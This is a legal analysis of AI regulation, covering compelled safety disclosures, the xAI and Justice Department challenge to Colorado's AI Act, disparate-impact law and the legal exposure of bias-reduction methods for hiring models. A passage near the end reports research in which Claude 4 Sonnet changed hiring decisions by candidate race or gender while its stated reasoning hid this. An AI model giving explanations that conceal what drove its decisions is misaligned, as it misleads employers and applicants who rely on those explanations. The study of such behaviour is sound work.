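A law could also require a developer to estimate how likely its model is to help someone cause a catastrophe, and to say whether its safeguards are adequate. That estimate would be an uncertain prediction, like the climate-risk reports. The Ninth Circuit has also blocked a California law that required online services to report on the risks their products posed to children and how they would reduce those risks. As Sokhansanj and Arnold explain, the court thought that law made businesses give opinions about which content was harmful. A state could reply that instructions for making a pathogen are dangerous regardless of anyone's politics, so a developer can assess that risk without taking a position on a contested issue. This reply is persuasive for a few severe harms but much less so for a broad category such as "harmful content".

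Safety reports are also hard to classify as commercial speech. The usual reason for relaxed review is that buyers need information, but most of the people a pathogen would endanger are not the developer's customers. Sokhansanj and Arnold advise legislators to ask for facts rather than judgments and to connect each disclosure to the product and its users. A safety law that followed this advice might require test results that business customers can use when choosing a model, but not the developer's overall opinion of the danger.

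If a court did apply strict scrutiny, it would probably accept preventing mass casualties as a compelling interest, but it could still strike down the law if less restrictive alternatives existed. In *Sanchez*, the court suggested that California could encourage voluntary disclosure or regulate emissions directly instead of requiring risk reports. On the same reasoning, a court could strike down an AI disclosure law that the legislature chose because it seemed gentler than a direct rule. Regulating a company's conduct, such as by requiring it to guard its model weights against theft, might burden speech less than compelling a report. A direct rule about what the model may say would raise its own speech problem.

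### Colorado's reports on discrimination

The second count of xAI's Colorado complaint challenged several disclosure duties together, but some fit the idea of commercial speech better than others. The 2024 statute's requirement that developers give deployers certain documents is the easiest to defend. When a bank licenses a model to assess loan applications, these documents describe the product it is buying, so they are close to ordinary commercial speech. A statement that the model approved 60% of men and 50% of women in a test would be factual, even if it embarrassed the developer.

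The duty to publish a summary of how a company managed discrimination risks was harder to defend, because the developer had to consider foreseeable harms using the state's unclear definition of algorithmic discrimination. A court could compare that with the climate-risk reports. The duty to notify the attorney general when a system had likely caused discrimination was probably the most vulnerable. It could force a developer to accuse itself or its customer of breaking the law, whereas the reports that survived in *Sanchez* did not require any company to admit fault. It also depended partly on how deployers used the system, much as value-chain emissions depend on other businesses. The state could answer that a car maker must report dangerous defects even when other people are driving.

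Colorado's 2026 replacement drops both of those duties but still requires developers to give documents to deployers. That requirement is the part of xAI's second count most likely to remain in dispute, so xAI is left with the challenge it is least likely to win. It has the best chance against the requirement to describe "known harmful or inappropriate uses", because a developer must decide for itself what is harmful. Colorado is outside the Ninth Circuit, so its federal judges may consider *Sanchez* and *X Corp.* but do not have to follow them.

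## Does a duty to prevent unequal outcomes require unlawful discrimination?

A company that finds its hiring model recommending fewer women than men faces legal risk whether or not it corrects the model. If it leaves the model alone, a woman may claim disparate impact, meaning that the model puts women at a disadvantage without good reason, even if the company didn't intend to discriminate. If the company corrects the model by taking sex into account, a man who isn't selected for an interview may claim disparate treatment, meaning that the company treated him worse because of his sex. In *Ames v. Ohio Department of Youth Services* (2025), the Supreme Court held that members of a majority group need no more proof than anyone else to win a disparate treatment case.

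The Justice Department argues that Colorado's 2024 statute pushed companies into disparate treatment to avoid disparate impact, and that the Constitution forbids states from doing that.

### The two counts

Cooper, Weaver and colleagues (2026), in *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*, describe the department's two counts. The first alleges that the statute "compels discrimination". Its argument has four steps:

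1. The statute makes companies liable for statistical disparities between groups, even unintended ones.
2. To avoid liability, companies must adjust their systems by race, sex or another protected trait.
3. Such an adjustment discriminates against the people who lose by it.
4. A state may not make private parties discriminate.

The second count alleges that the statute "authorizes discrimination" through its exception for expanding a pool of applicants or customers to increase diversity or redress historical discrimination:

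1. The exception lets companies discriminate on purpose if they have one of those aims.
2. Colorado is responsible for that discrimination because it wrote the permission into law.
3. Colorado lacks the evidence of specific past wrongs that could justify it.

When it joined the case, the Justice Department (2026) also said that laws like Colorado's force models to "produce false results". That objection adds little to either count, because equal protection concerns how government treats people, not whether a model's output is accurate.

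The repeal may prevent a court from ever ruling on these claims. But the argument in the first count would apply to any law that holds companies responsible for unequal outcomes, so other states have reason to care whether it is correct.

### When the state gives the order

The last step of the first count is the most secure. *Peterson v. City of Greenville* (1963) arose when ten Black boys and girls sat down at the lunch counter of a Kress department store in South Carolina. A city ordinance required restaurants to serve the races in separate areas 35 feet apart. The manager closed the counter and asked everyone to leave. The ten stayed, and a local court convicted them of trespass.

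A private restaurant's decision to exclude someone does not by itself violate the Fourteenth Amendment, which restricts only government. The Supreme Court nevertheless reversed the convictions because the city had taken the decision away from the restaurant. The manager might have excluded the group anyway, but that did not change the result.

Justice Antonin Scalia applied the same principle to modern discrimination law in *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), a case about firefighters' promotions. If the federal government may not discriminate by race, he reasoned, it may not order employers to do so either. In his view, disparate-impact law often does this by making employers look at the racial results of their practices and change the practices in response. He did not think it mattered that the law stops short of requiring quotas. Discrimination would still occur, "just one step up the chain",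 if an employer deliberately designed its hiring to produce the same result as a quota.

Scalia wrote only for himself and said the constitutional question was not easy. *The War between Disparate Impact and Equal Protection* (2009), which the Cato Institute published soon afterwards, takes its title from his prediction that the two principles would eventually conflict. The Supreme Court has still not decided which would prevail.

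*Peterson* also differs from the Colorado case because Greenville's ordinance specified exactly how restaurants had to treat each race, whereas Colorado required developers to use reasonable care against algorithmic discrimination. The Justice Department therefore has to show that the duty of care amounted in practice to an order to discriminate. Whether it can depends on the first two steps of its argument.

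### Statistics and liability

The first step is doubtful because the statute covered only "unlawful" differences in treatment or impact. If "unlawful" refers to other discrimination laws, the defences in those laws should apply too.

The main federal employment law, Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, shows how much those defences matter. Its original text banned only disparate treatment. In *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), the Supreme Court read it to cover disparate impact as well, and Congress wrote that rule into the statute in 1991. Under the current rule, the worker must first show that a particular practice causes a disparity. The employer can then defend the practice by proving that it is job-related and consistent with business necessity. If the employer succeeds, the worker can still win by identifying an alternative that would serve the employer's needs with less disparity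 and that the employer refuses to adopt.

Suppose a model ranks applicants for a forklift job by their experience driving forklifts, and more men than women rank highly. The employer has a good defence, because experience probably matters to the work. If the model instead favours applicants who played American football at school, the defence is poor, and removing that factor would not discriminate against anyone.

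Housing law has similar limits. In *Texas Department of Housing & Community Affairs v. Inclusive Communities Project* (2015), a Dallas organisation complained that Texas had awarded too many tax credits for low-income housing in mostly Black inner-city areas and too few in mostly white suburbs. The Supreme Court held, by five votes to four, that the Fair Housing Act covers disparate impact. The Court relied partly on Congress's 1988 amendments to the Act, passed after all nine federal appeals courts to consider the issue had reached the same conclusion.

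The majority also warned that liability based only on a statistical disparity would raise serious constitutional questions, because companies might adopt racial quotas to protect themselves. It therefore required "robust causality", meaning that the plaintiff must identify a policy that caused the disparity. Defendants may also keep a policy that is necessary to achieve a valid interest. The Court, quoting *Griggs*, said the law should remove "artificial, arbitrary, and unnecessary barriers".

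Courts have rejected claims under these limits. When the Texas case returned to the trial court, the judge applied what he called a more onerous burden of proof, and the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Texas (2016) found that the organisation had not met it. The same organisation later sued apartment owners who refused tenants with federal housing vouchers, but the federal appeals court for Texas upheld the dismissal of that suit for lack of robust causation, as Justia's *Inclusive Communities Project, Inc. v. Lincoln Property Co* (2019) summarises. Morris-Sammons (2025), in *Pleading for Housing Justice*, criticises courts for applying the causation requirement without regard to the history of segregation. That criticism is hard to reconcile with the idea that a disparity alone leads to liability.

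A court could read Colorado's statute with the same limits, and judges generally prefer a reading that avoids a constitutional problem. This would be difficult because the legislature did not say which other laws it meant, and because a federal court has no final authority over the meaning of a state law, though it could ask the Colorado Supreme Court.

The Justice Department's better argument is that companies would have to act "without any judicial finding of unlawfulness", according to its complaint, which the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse quotes. A developer can't know in advance whether a court would accept its defence. The department therefore predicts that the developer would treat every disparity as a legal risk and remove it by "demographic calibration".

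That prediction may be right about some companies. But employers have faced the same uncertainty under Title VII since 1971, and when the Supreme Court considered the danger of quotas in *Inclusive Communities*, it limited disparate-impact claims instead of abolishing them. If fear of liability were enough to make a law unconstitutional, the federal statutes would also be at risk of being struck down. Scalia was willing to consider that conclusion, but no majority of the Court has adopted it.

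### Reasonable care and equal results

The second step assumes that a developer can comply only by adjusting for protected traits. Reasonable care normally requires sensible precautions, and a company that takes them is not liable merely because some risk remains. A developer could check whether its model predicts job performance, drop factors that don't help predict it, or warn customers against uses where the model works badly. None of these methods requires the developer to treat a man and a woman with the same record differently.

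The department would have had a stronger case if Colorado had set a numerical target. Federal employment agencies have long used a rule of thumb that a selection rate below 80% of the highest group's rate is evidence of adverse impact. If Colorado's attorney general had required developers to meet that ratio, a developer whose model was accurate but fell short might have had little choice but to adjust scores by group. Because there were no final rules, the department had no such target to challenge in its complaint.

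The type of lawsuit also matters because, outside free-speech cases, a facial challenge usually succeeds only if the law has no valid applications, or at least no plainly legitimate scope. Requiring a developer to remove an irrelevant factor from a hiring model looks like a valid application of Colorado's duty. The department might do better with an as-applied challenge by a developer that had tried every neutral method and still faced a penalty.

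### What New Haven did wrong

Even if the law allows neutral corrections, a developer may worry that making one to reduce a racial disparity counts as discrimination. The majority opinion in *Ricci* gives some support to that worry.

In 2003, the city of New Haven, Connecticut, tested firefighters for promotion to captain or lieutenant. On the captain's examination, 64% of white candidates passed, compared with 37.5% of Black and Hispanic candidates. On the lieutenant's examination, the pass rates were 58.1% for white, 31.6% for Black and 20% for Hispanic candidates. If the city had accepted the results, it could not have considered any Black candidate for the positions then vacant. The city threw out the results because it feared a disparate-impact suit, and firefighters who had done well on the examinations sued.

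The U.S. Supreme Court (2009) ruled five to four for the firefighters. The city argued that it had treated everyone alike because it promoted nobody. Justice Anthony Kennedy, writing for the majority, answered that the city had discarded the results because of the race of the people who passed. That was disparate treatment unless the city had a lawful justification beyond good intentions.

The firefighters argued that avoiding disparate impact can never justify disparate treatment, while the city argued that a good-faith fear of liability was enough. Kennedy rejected both positions and required a "strong basis in evidence" that the employer would otherwise be liable. The pass rates were far below the 80% guideline, but they established only the first stage of a disparate-impact claim. New Haven also needed strong evidence that its exams were not job-related or that it had refused an equally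 valid alternative with less disparity, but it had no strong evidence of either.

A bad ratio therefore gives a developer reason to investigate a model, but does not by itself permit the developer to change people's results by race. The ruling also undermines the Justice Department's claim that statistics determine liability, because New Haven had alarming statistics and the Court still thought the city would probably have won a disparate-impact case.

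Developers could benefit even more from the majority's statement that Title VII does not stop an employer from considering, before it gives a test, how to design one that is fair to people of every race. New Haven's mistake was to act after candidates had spent months studying and had taken the examinations under announced rules. A developer that compares several versions of a hiring model before release is closer to the design stage, whereas a company that reruns a ranking because too few Black applicants made the shortlist is acting more like New Haven.

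Many models fall between those cases. A developer may release a model, see a disparity among real applicants and retrain the model for the next round. The later applicants have no results to lose, but the developer still retrained the model because of the disparity among the earlier ones.

The majority in *Ricci* also did not decide what the Constitution requires. It interpreted a statute that applies to employers, so the decision can't settle whether Colorado may impose a duty on developers.

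### Neutral rules with group effects in mind

The closest constitutional guidance comes from a dispute over Thomas Jefferson High School for Science and Technology, a selective public school in Fairfax County, Virginia. In 2020, the school board dropped the standardised tests and the $100 application fee. It reserved places for pupils from each middle school, equal in number to 1.5% of that school's eighth grade. Evaluators considered grades, an essay, a description of the applicant's skills and "experience factors" such as poverty or learning English. They saw each applicant's number but not the applicant's name or race.

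Asian American pupils had received 65% to 75% of offers in the previous five years. In the first year of the new policy, they made up 48.59% of applicants and received 54.36% of offers. The group Coalition for TJ sued, arguing that the board had used neutral rules to reduce the number of Asian Americans. The trial judge compared the offers before and after the change and agreed.

The federal appeals court for Virginia reversed by two votes to one. Under its opinion, which appears in Coalition for TJ's *TJ Appendix to Cert Petition* (2023), a neutral policy faces strict scrutiny only if it has a disproportionate impact on a racial group and the government adopted it with a discriminatory purpose. The majority found no such impact, because Asian American applicants still succeeded more often than any other group, and the number of low-income Asian Americans offered places rose from one to 51.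 It also found no evidence that the board had wanted to harm Asian Americans. As Education Week (2023) reported, a concurring judge pointed out that conservative justices had themselves promoted race-neutral plans.

The court's finding on impact is easier to criticise than its finding on purpose. Verdict's *Fourth Circuit High School Case from Virginia* (2023) calls the court's definition of disparate impact "seemingly dubious", but notes that either finding was enough to defeat the claim. If a board deliberately cut one group's places, the group's continued success should not excuse it. Justice Samuel Alito, joined by Justice Clarence Thomas, made much the same objection in his 2024 dissent from the Supreme Court's decision not to hear the case, *Coalition for TJ v. Fairfax County School Board*. He called the appeals court's understanding of intentional discrimination "patently incorrect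 and dangerous".

Virginia and 20 Other States (2023) had urged the Court to take the case, relying on its statement in *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard* (*SFFA*), decided that June, that government can't do indirectly what it may not do directly. That principle clearly forbids a disguised quota. It is harder to say whether a neutral rule counts as disguised discrimination whenever the officials who adopted it hoped it would help one group. If so, the Court would have to explain why, in *Inclusive Communities*, it told judges to remedy racial disparities through race-neutral means and accepted that housing authorities may use neutral tools to encourage diversity.

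The Supreme Court declined to hear the case, so it neither approved nor rejected the appeals court's reasoning. For now, the appeals court's decision helps a state defend a law requiring developers to remove unjustified factors from their models, even if legislators know which groups would benefit. It would not protect a law requiring developers to find a hidden substitute for race.

### Race, sex and other traits

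The level of constitutional scrutiny varies among Colorado's protected traits. A state would face strict scrutiny if it pressed developers to adjust for race, and intermediate scrutiny if it pressed them to adjust for sex. The Supreme Court made intermediate scrutiny more demanding in *United States v. Virginia* (1996) by requiring an "exceedingly persuasive" justification.

Whether a law classifies people by sex or by race can decide a case. In *Califano v. Webster* (1977), the Supreme Court upheld a formula that gave retired women higher Social Security benefits than men with similar earnings, because it compensated for the worse treatment of women in the job market. The government did not have to link each woman's benefit to a particular employer's wrongdoing. A similar formula based on race would almost certainly be struck down today.

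Government needs only a rational basis for most distinctions based on age or disability. If Colorado required a hiring model to make allowances for applicants who use screen readers, the equal-protection objection would be very weak. So even if the Justice Department is right about race, that alone would not make the whole duty of care invalid.

These distinctions help employers less. Title VII restricts disparate treatment by sex much as it does by race, and it forbids employers to adjust employment test scores on either ground. Even if a state could defend its law under intermediate scrutiny, that would not excuse an employer that broke this federal rule.

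### Is debiasing a racial classification?

The third step of the first count treats any adjustment for a protected trait as discrimination. Law professors have debated this mainly for group-aware debiasing, which reduces a model's disparities by using people's race, sex or other protected traits. The Justice Department's complaint uses the broader term "demographic-conscious", which could also cover merely measuring outcomes by group and then choosing a fairer model.

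Pauline Kim rejects that broad view in *Race-Aware Algorithms* (2022). She argues that many efforts to debias a model are ways of avoiding discrimination and need no special justification as affirmative action. A developer makes hundreds of choices about what to predict, which data to use and how to weigh errors, and no applicant is entitled to the model that different choices would have produced. If the first version relied on data that understated Black workers' performance, correcting it would not deprive white applicants of anything they deserved. Kim argues that *Ricci* is different because New Haven upset expectations it had already created.

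In *Is Algorithmic Affirmative Action Legal?* (2020), Jason Bent accepts the affirmative-action label more readily but still defends the practice. He argues that some race-aware methods should survive Title VII and, when a government uses them, strict scrutiny. He also recommends looking for formally race-neutral methods that serve the same goal, which would avoid part of the dispute.

Deborah Hellman's *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness* (2020) argues that a model may sometimes use race more directly, to decide which other information to rely on, and that this need not be disparate treatment. A trait may predict an outcome well for one group and badly for another. For instance, frequent changes of address might signal financial trouble among some borrowers but not among those whose landlords often refuse to renew their leases.

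Her argument is the hardest to defend in court because two borrowers with identical records could receive different scores when one is Black and the other is white. A judge would probably call that a racial classification even if the model became more accurate overall. In *Manhart*, the employer that charged women more for their pensions lost even though it had accurately predicted that women would live longer on average.

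All three professors wrote before *SFFA* (2023), in which the Court ended race-conscious admissions at Harvard and the University of North Carolina. The Court rejected Harvard's claim that it never counted race against anyone, reasoning that admissions are zero-sum, so an advantage for some applicants is a disadvantage for others. The same is true when a model fills 20 interview slots. *SFFA* weakens Bent's constitutional argument in particular, because the Court left very little room for racial preferences that respond to discrimination in society at large.

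Kim's argument is stronger, at least where the finished model gives the same score to people with the same record. In *SFFA*, admissions officers considered the race of individual applicants, whereas a developer might use group data only to find out that a factor is unreliable. But *Ricci* remains an obstacle, since New Haven also treated every candidate the same and the Court still found that the city had acted because of race. Until a court considers an actual debiased model, a developer is safest if it can show, with evidence other than the disparity itself, that each change corrects a fault in the model.

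### The diversity exception

The second count begins with a reading of the exception that is probably wrong, since the exception most naturally covers only wider recruitment. The *Ricci* majority said it did not question employers' efforts to give all groups a fair opportunity to apply. If the exception covered only such efforts, it hardly authorised discrimination.

Even if a court read Colorado's exception more broadly, so that a lender could use AI to favour Black applicants, the department would still have to show that Colorado was responsible for the lender's choice. Justice John Marshall Harlan, writing separately in *Peterson*, stressed that the Fourteenth Amendment does not restrict private choices unless the state is involved in a way that makes it responsible for them. Failing to prohibit a choice does not normally make a state responsible for it. The exception also applied only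 to Colorado's new definition of algorithmic discrimination, so the lender could still be liable under federal and state lending laws.

*Reitman v. Mulkey* (1967) is the department's best precedent on this point. California voters had amended the state constitution to let property owners refuse to sell or rent to anyone they chose. The Supreme Court struck the amendment down because it would encourage private racial discrimination, even though it did not require any. But the amendment repealed existing protections and stopped the legislature from restoring them, which Colorado's exception did not do.

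A different version of the argument would avoid the problem of private choice. If a law protected Black applicants from biased software but not white applicants, the state itself would be drawing a racial line. Colorado's wording is less one-sided. For example, an employer could use the "diversity" part of the exception to recruit more men as nurses. The part about historical discrimination is more vulnerable to this argument because it is plainly aimed at particular groups.

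If the exception did face strict scrutiny as a racial preference, Colorado would almost certainly lose. In *City of Richmond v. J.A. Croson Co.* (1989), Richmond required its main construction contractors to give at least 30% of the value of each contract to minority-owned businesses. The city pointed out that half its population was Black but minority-owned firms had received less than 1% of its main contracts. The Supreme Court found this insufficient because the city should have compared that share with the number of qualified minority-owned firms, rather than with the population, and because it had not identified discrimination in its own construction industry. The city had also included groups such as Aleuts in the program without evidence that Richmond had ever discriminated against them.

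*SFFA* confirmed that a government may use race to remedy specific, identified discrimination that broke the law, but not to remedy past discrimination in society generally. Colorado's phrase "historical discrimination" is not limited to the first kind. The state would have had a better chance of defending preferences based on sex, though it would still have needed evidence.

### What the federal government has changed

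The case against Colorado is part of a wider federal campaign against disparate-impact liability. In April 2025, President Trump signed an executive order, *Restoring Equality of Opportunity and Meritocracy*, directing agencies to give enforcement of disparate-impact liability a low priority and to start repealing regulations that depend on it. In a second order that December, he accused Colorado's statute of forcing models to produce false results and created a Justice Department task force to sue states over AI laws. However, Cooper and colleagues note that the department did not mention the task force when it joined xAI's case.

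Agencies followed the first order throughout 2026:

- The Transportation Department announced in June that it was rescinding its disparate-impact rule, according to Claims Journal's *Trump Transportation Department Rescinds 'Disparate Impact' Civil Rights Regulation* (2026).
- ABC News' *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule* (2026) reported a similar change for schools in July.
- The Federal Trade Commission stopped enforcing disparate-impact claims by August, as Berry (2026) reported in *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact*.
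- The health department also issued a final rule, which is the subject of KFF's *HHS’s Elimination of Disparate Impact to Determine Discrimination* (2026).

The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces employment discrimination law, has moved in the same direction. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the commission sent the White House a proposal to withdraw decades-old guidelines on hiring practices.

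None of this repeals a statute. Title VII expressly allows disparate-impact claims, and the Supreme Court has held that the Fair Housing Act does too. Workers and tenants can therefore still sue over a biased model even if no federal agency will help them, and only Congress or the Court can take that right away.

The retreat matters more where the rule existed only in regulations. Title VI of the Civil Rights Act bars racial discrimination by organisations that receive federal money, including most schools and hospitals. The Supreme Court held in *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001) that private plaintiffs can't sue to enforce disparate-impact regulations under Title VI, so when an agency repeals such a regulation, neither the agency nor private plaintiffs can enforce it.

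The law on lending is less settled, because the Equal Credit Opportunity Act does not explicitly mention disparate impact and the Supreme Court has never decided whether the Act covers such claims. On 29 October 2026, the National Urban League and a group of Massachusetts community developers sued the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau for eliminating or narrowing three protections in its lending rules (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*). Whatever happens to the rules, courts will have to interpret the statute themselves, because they no longer defer to an agency's reading of an unclear law.

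These changes could have narrowed Colorado's old duty of care. If a disparity was "unlawful" only when another law prohibited it, each federal repeal removed some disparities from the definition, unless a state law still covered them. Colorado's new statute relies on the state's discrimination laws, which federal agencies can't repeal. If a court applies those laws to an unintended disparity in a model's outputs, the Justice Department could bring its first count again.

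## Which ways of reducing bias use group membership?

Developers can reduce a disparity in several ways, some much riskier in law than others. *Bias and Fairness in Large Language Models* (2023), a survey of these methods, sorts them by the stage at which a developer intervenes. In a discrimination case, that stage matters less than the point at which the method uses people's race or sex. A developer may need that information to train the model, only to test it, or to decide about a particular person. The last use carries the most legal risk, because a rejected applicant can point to someone of another race who had the same record and got the job.

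### The four-fifths guideline

Suppose a warehouse company uses a model to fill 420 jobs. The model selects 300 of the 600 applicants in group A, or 50%, and 120 of the 400 in group B, or 30%. The ratio of the lower rate to the higher is 0.6.

The four-fifths guideline, in the Code of Federal Regulations (2024), sets the warning level at a selection-rate ratio of 0.8. With the number of jobs fixed, each additional job for group B must come from group A. Moving 26 jobs leaves the ratio just below 0.8. Moving 27 raises it to 0.81, with 273 jobs for group A (a selection rate of 45.5%) and 147 for group B (36.75%). Equal selection rates would require moving 48.

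Even then, the company might be found to have caused adverse impact, because the guideline allows agencies to find it above 0.8 if the difference is both statistically and practically significant. If both groups had the same prospects, a gap as large as the remaining 8.75 percentage points would arise by chance less than 1% of the time. In a small firm, however, a ratio of 0.6 might be only weak evidence of adverse impact.

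The federal government is also abandoning the guideline. In June 2026, the Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on law, concluded that the employment guidelines containing it were unconstitutional. The office's opinion, *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), argues that they push employers towards decisions based on race. NT Lakis' *OPM Removes Uniform Guidelines References from Federal Hiring Regulations* reports that the government's personnel agency dropped them from its hiring rules on 31 July. National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026) points out that the opinion leaves private and state-law claims in place, so a worker could still present the ratio to a court as evidence.

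The table shows when each technique needs protected traits. The last column is a judgment about the risk of a disparate treatment claim, since courts have not ruled on most of these methods.

| Technique | In training | In testing | When deciding | Legal exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate thresholds | Not necessarily | Yes | Yes | High |
| Removing a proxy | No | Usually | No | Low if the factor is irrelevant to the job |
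| Swapping gendered words | Gendered words only | Yes | No | Low |
| Reweighting data | Yes | Yes | No | Moderate |
| Fairness penalty | Yes | Yes | No | Moderate, higher with a numerical target |
| Choosing the least disparate model | No | Yes | No | Fairly low, but disputed |
| Prompt to ignore race | No | Yes | No | Low |

### Separate thresholds

The most direct way to move the 27 jobs is to use two cut-off scores. If the original cut-off was 70, the company might raise it to 72 for group A and lower it to 67 for group B. The 27 jobs would then go to applicants in group B who scored 67 to 69 instead of applicants in group A who scored 70 or 71.

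This method gives the company exact control over the result, but it treats individuals differently by group. An applicant from group A with 71 points fails, while one from group B with 67 passes. Title VII's ban on adjusting test scores by race or sex is an obvious obstacle. A company might argue that a model's rating of a CV is not a "test", but it would still have to explain why the applicant with the better score was rejected.

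### Removing a proxy

A proxy is a factor that partly stands in for a protected trait. Suppose the model gives extra points to people who live within five miles of the warehouse, and more of group A live there. The company could drop that factor, score everyone again and take the top 420. This might remove 40 people from group A and 10 from group B, and add 13 others from group A and 37 from group B. The totals would again be 273 from group A and 147 from group B.

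Dropping the factor changes more people's results than using separate thresholds does, and some members of group B do worse. But two applicants with the same record always get the same score. The company also can't choose the outcome in advance, since the change might move five jobs or 60.

The Office of Legal Counsel takes the stricter view that even a race-neutral step is intentional discrimination if its purpose is to alter the racial balance. Courts don't have to follow its opinion, but a company would be wise to keep evidence that distance from the warehouse doesn't predict good work. If distance does predict it, perhaps because people who live nearby stay longer, the company would be giving up accuracy to change the balance and would have a weaker defence.

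Proxies are harder to remove when a language model screens CVs, because it reads the whole CV and can pick up many clues at once. Deleting names is therefore not enough. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) took anonymised CVs and added one line naming a college alumni network, either at Howard or Morehouse, which are historically Black colleges, or at Georgetown or Emory. The models favoured candidates linked to the Black colleges. The line might also have signalled prestige or something else about the college, but the bias shrank when the researchers neutralised the models' internal representation of race.

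### Changing the data or the training objective

A developer can also change what the model learns. The simplest way is the word-swapping on xAI's list of methods. In an example from *It's All in the Name* (2019), the training text shows women and men cleaning the kitchen equally often, so the model is less likely to connect cleaning with women.

Lu, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Gender Bias in Neural Natural Language Processing*, tested word swapping on a system that works out which person a pronoun refers to. They measured bias by how much more strongly the system linked occupations to "he" than to "she", or the reverse. Swapping cut that measure by 66%, while accuracy on the standard test rose slightly, from 67.2 to 67.4. They didn't swap words that referred to a named person, so "Queen Elizabeth" would not become "King Elizabeth". Cruder swapping can produce nonsense. *Fairness and Bias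 in Multimodal AI* (2024) cites a sentence about a man having hot flashes because of menopause, and adds that the larger dataset takes longer to train on.

Word-swapping carries little risk of a discrimination claim because it doesn't use any applicant's sex. A developer might still object to a law requiring it, based on xAI's theory that every such change alters the model's expression.

Reweighting leaves the text or records as they are but makes some count for more. Suppose the company trains a new model on its 1,000 past decisions, in which it selected 50% of group A and 30% of group B. It could count each selected member of group B as 1.4 people and each rejected member as 0.83. The weights for group A would be 0.84 and 1.16. Both groups would then have a selection rate of 42% in the weighted data, so learning the difference between them would do less to reduce the model's training error.

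A fairness penalty works during training, which normally adjusts a model to reduce its prediction errors. With the penalty, training minimises those errors plus a multiple of the gap between the groups. A small multiple barely affects the model, while a large one narrows the gap but leaves more errors.

Both methods use the group of every person in the training data, but the finished model can score a new applicant without that information. Whether the methods are legal probably depends on why the developer used them. If past managers had underrated good workers in group B, reweighting would correct a fault in the records. If the records were sound, reweighting would be harder to distinguish from racial balancing. A penalty has a further problem, because the model may close the gap by rewarding something irrelevant that is common in group B, such as attending a particular school. Two people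 with the same record would still get the same score, but the school would be a substitute for race. A developer that increased the penalty until the ratio reached exactly 0.8 would also have created written evidence of a numerical target.

### Choosing among equally accurate models

Developers can often avoid these problems by training several models and comparing them. *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* (2024) explains that many models can be equally accurate overall but disagree about particular people. In the warehouse example, the company might train 50 models on different samples of its records. If several predicted performance equally well, it could choose one that selected 273 people from group A and 147 from group B.

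The company uses group data only to compare the finished models, and the model it chooses applies the same rule to everyone. But some applicants in group A will miss out on jobs they would have gotten under another model, and the company made its choice partly because of the racial totals. People who read *Ricci* broadly disagree about cases like this with those who think it allows employers to consider fairness before they test anyone.

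Title VII seems to encourage employers to choose the less disparate of two equally good models, since an employer can lose a disparate-impact case by refusing such an alternative. The Office of Legal Counsel accepts this rule and regards the refusal as a sign of intentional discrimination. That is difficult to reconcile with its broader view that a neutral change made to alter the racial balance is also intentional discrimination. An employer could then be suspected of discrimination for keeping the more disparate model, yet break the law by switching to reduce the disparity. Unless a court adopts the office's broader view, choosing the less disparate model looks reasonably safe.

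It is hard to decide when an alternative is equally good and how long to search for one. The Office of Legal Counsel would require the alternative to match the original in both cost and effectiveness, and would reject a worker's claim if either was reasonably debatable. *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025) reports that the federal housing department has taken a more generous position, that some extra cost does not rule out an alternative. The paper proposes that a firm keep training models only while the expected reduction in disparity is worth the effort. This gives an employer a reasoned place to stop, since one more model might always be slightly better.

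A search can also cover different types of model, as *Selecting for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025) does for mortgage lending. Rejected borrowers and workers would find such a search much harder than the company would, because the simplest methods require access to the company's model or much of its training data, as *Audits Under Resource, Data, and Access Constraints* (2025) notes.

### Telling a model to ignore race

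A company that uses a general language model may not be able to retrain it but can add an instruction to the prompt. Tamkin, Askell and colleagues at Anthropic (2023) tested this on Claude 2.0, now a very old model, in *Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions*. They had a language model write 96 yes-or-no questions about decisions such as approving a mortgage or making a job offer, and kept the 70 that passed their own review. They varied the age, race and gender of the person in each question, which produced 9,450 versions.

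Without instructions about bias, Claude tended to favour women, non-binary people and people who weren't white, and to disfavour people over 60. The researchers then told it that considering protected traits was illegal, or asked it to decide as if those traits had been removed from the profile. These prompts reduced the average effect to about 0.15 on the researchers' scale. An effect of that size would raise a 50% chance of approval to about 54%. The new answers correlated about 92% with the old ones. The questions had no correct answers, so the researchers couldn't measure whether the decisions became more or less accurate.

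Karvonen and Marks found that such prompts were less reliable in realistic conditions. They gave models real CVs from information technology workers, changing only the names to suggest a different race or sex. Four kinds of anti-bias instruction worked well when the task was simple. They then added a company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page. With Meta's details, the bias of one model, Mistral Small 24B, rose from about 2 to 11 percentage points in favour of Black candidates. Across the experiments, interview rates differed by up to 12 points, always in favour of Black or female candidates.

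The researchers suspected that Meta's language about diversity caused the bias, but the bias remained after they deleted it. The models' written reasoning didn't reveal the bias. In one test, Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision on 63 CVs when the name changed, but never mentioned race or gender in its explanations. Those explanations would have misled an employer that relied on them as proof of fair treatment.

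Karvonen and Marks had more success changing the models' internal processing. A model represents the text it reads as long lists of numbers, and the researchers found the pattern in those numbers that differed most between descriptions of Black and white people. While the model assessed a candidate, they set that pattern to a neutral midpoint, and they did the same for gender. The remaining bias was always below 2.5 points and usually below one. Scores on MMLU, a general knowledge test, fell by between 0.1 points for Mistral and 3.7 for one version of Google's Gemma 3.

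This technique needs examples labelled by race to find the pattern, but the software makes the same adjustment for every candidate and doesn't need data on anyone's race. It resembles a blind audition, which the Office of Legal Counsel lists among legitimate ways to choose employees, so the legal risk seems low. However, the researchers could apply it only to models whose internal workings they could edit. An employer that rents access to a commercial model would have to rely on the developer to apply it.

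### Which way are models biased now?

The largest recent comparison suggests that the direction of bias has changed. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, asked 14 models to act as hiring managers for about 6,000 real job postings. For each model, they created 24,024 pairs of candidates who were identical except that one had a typically Black name and the other a typically white one. The model had to answer yes or no to offering a telephone interview.

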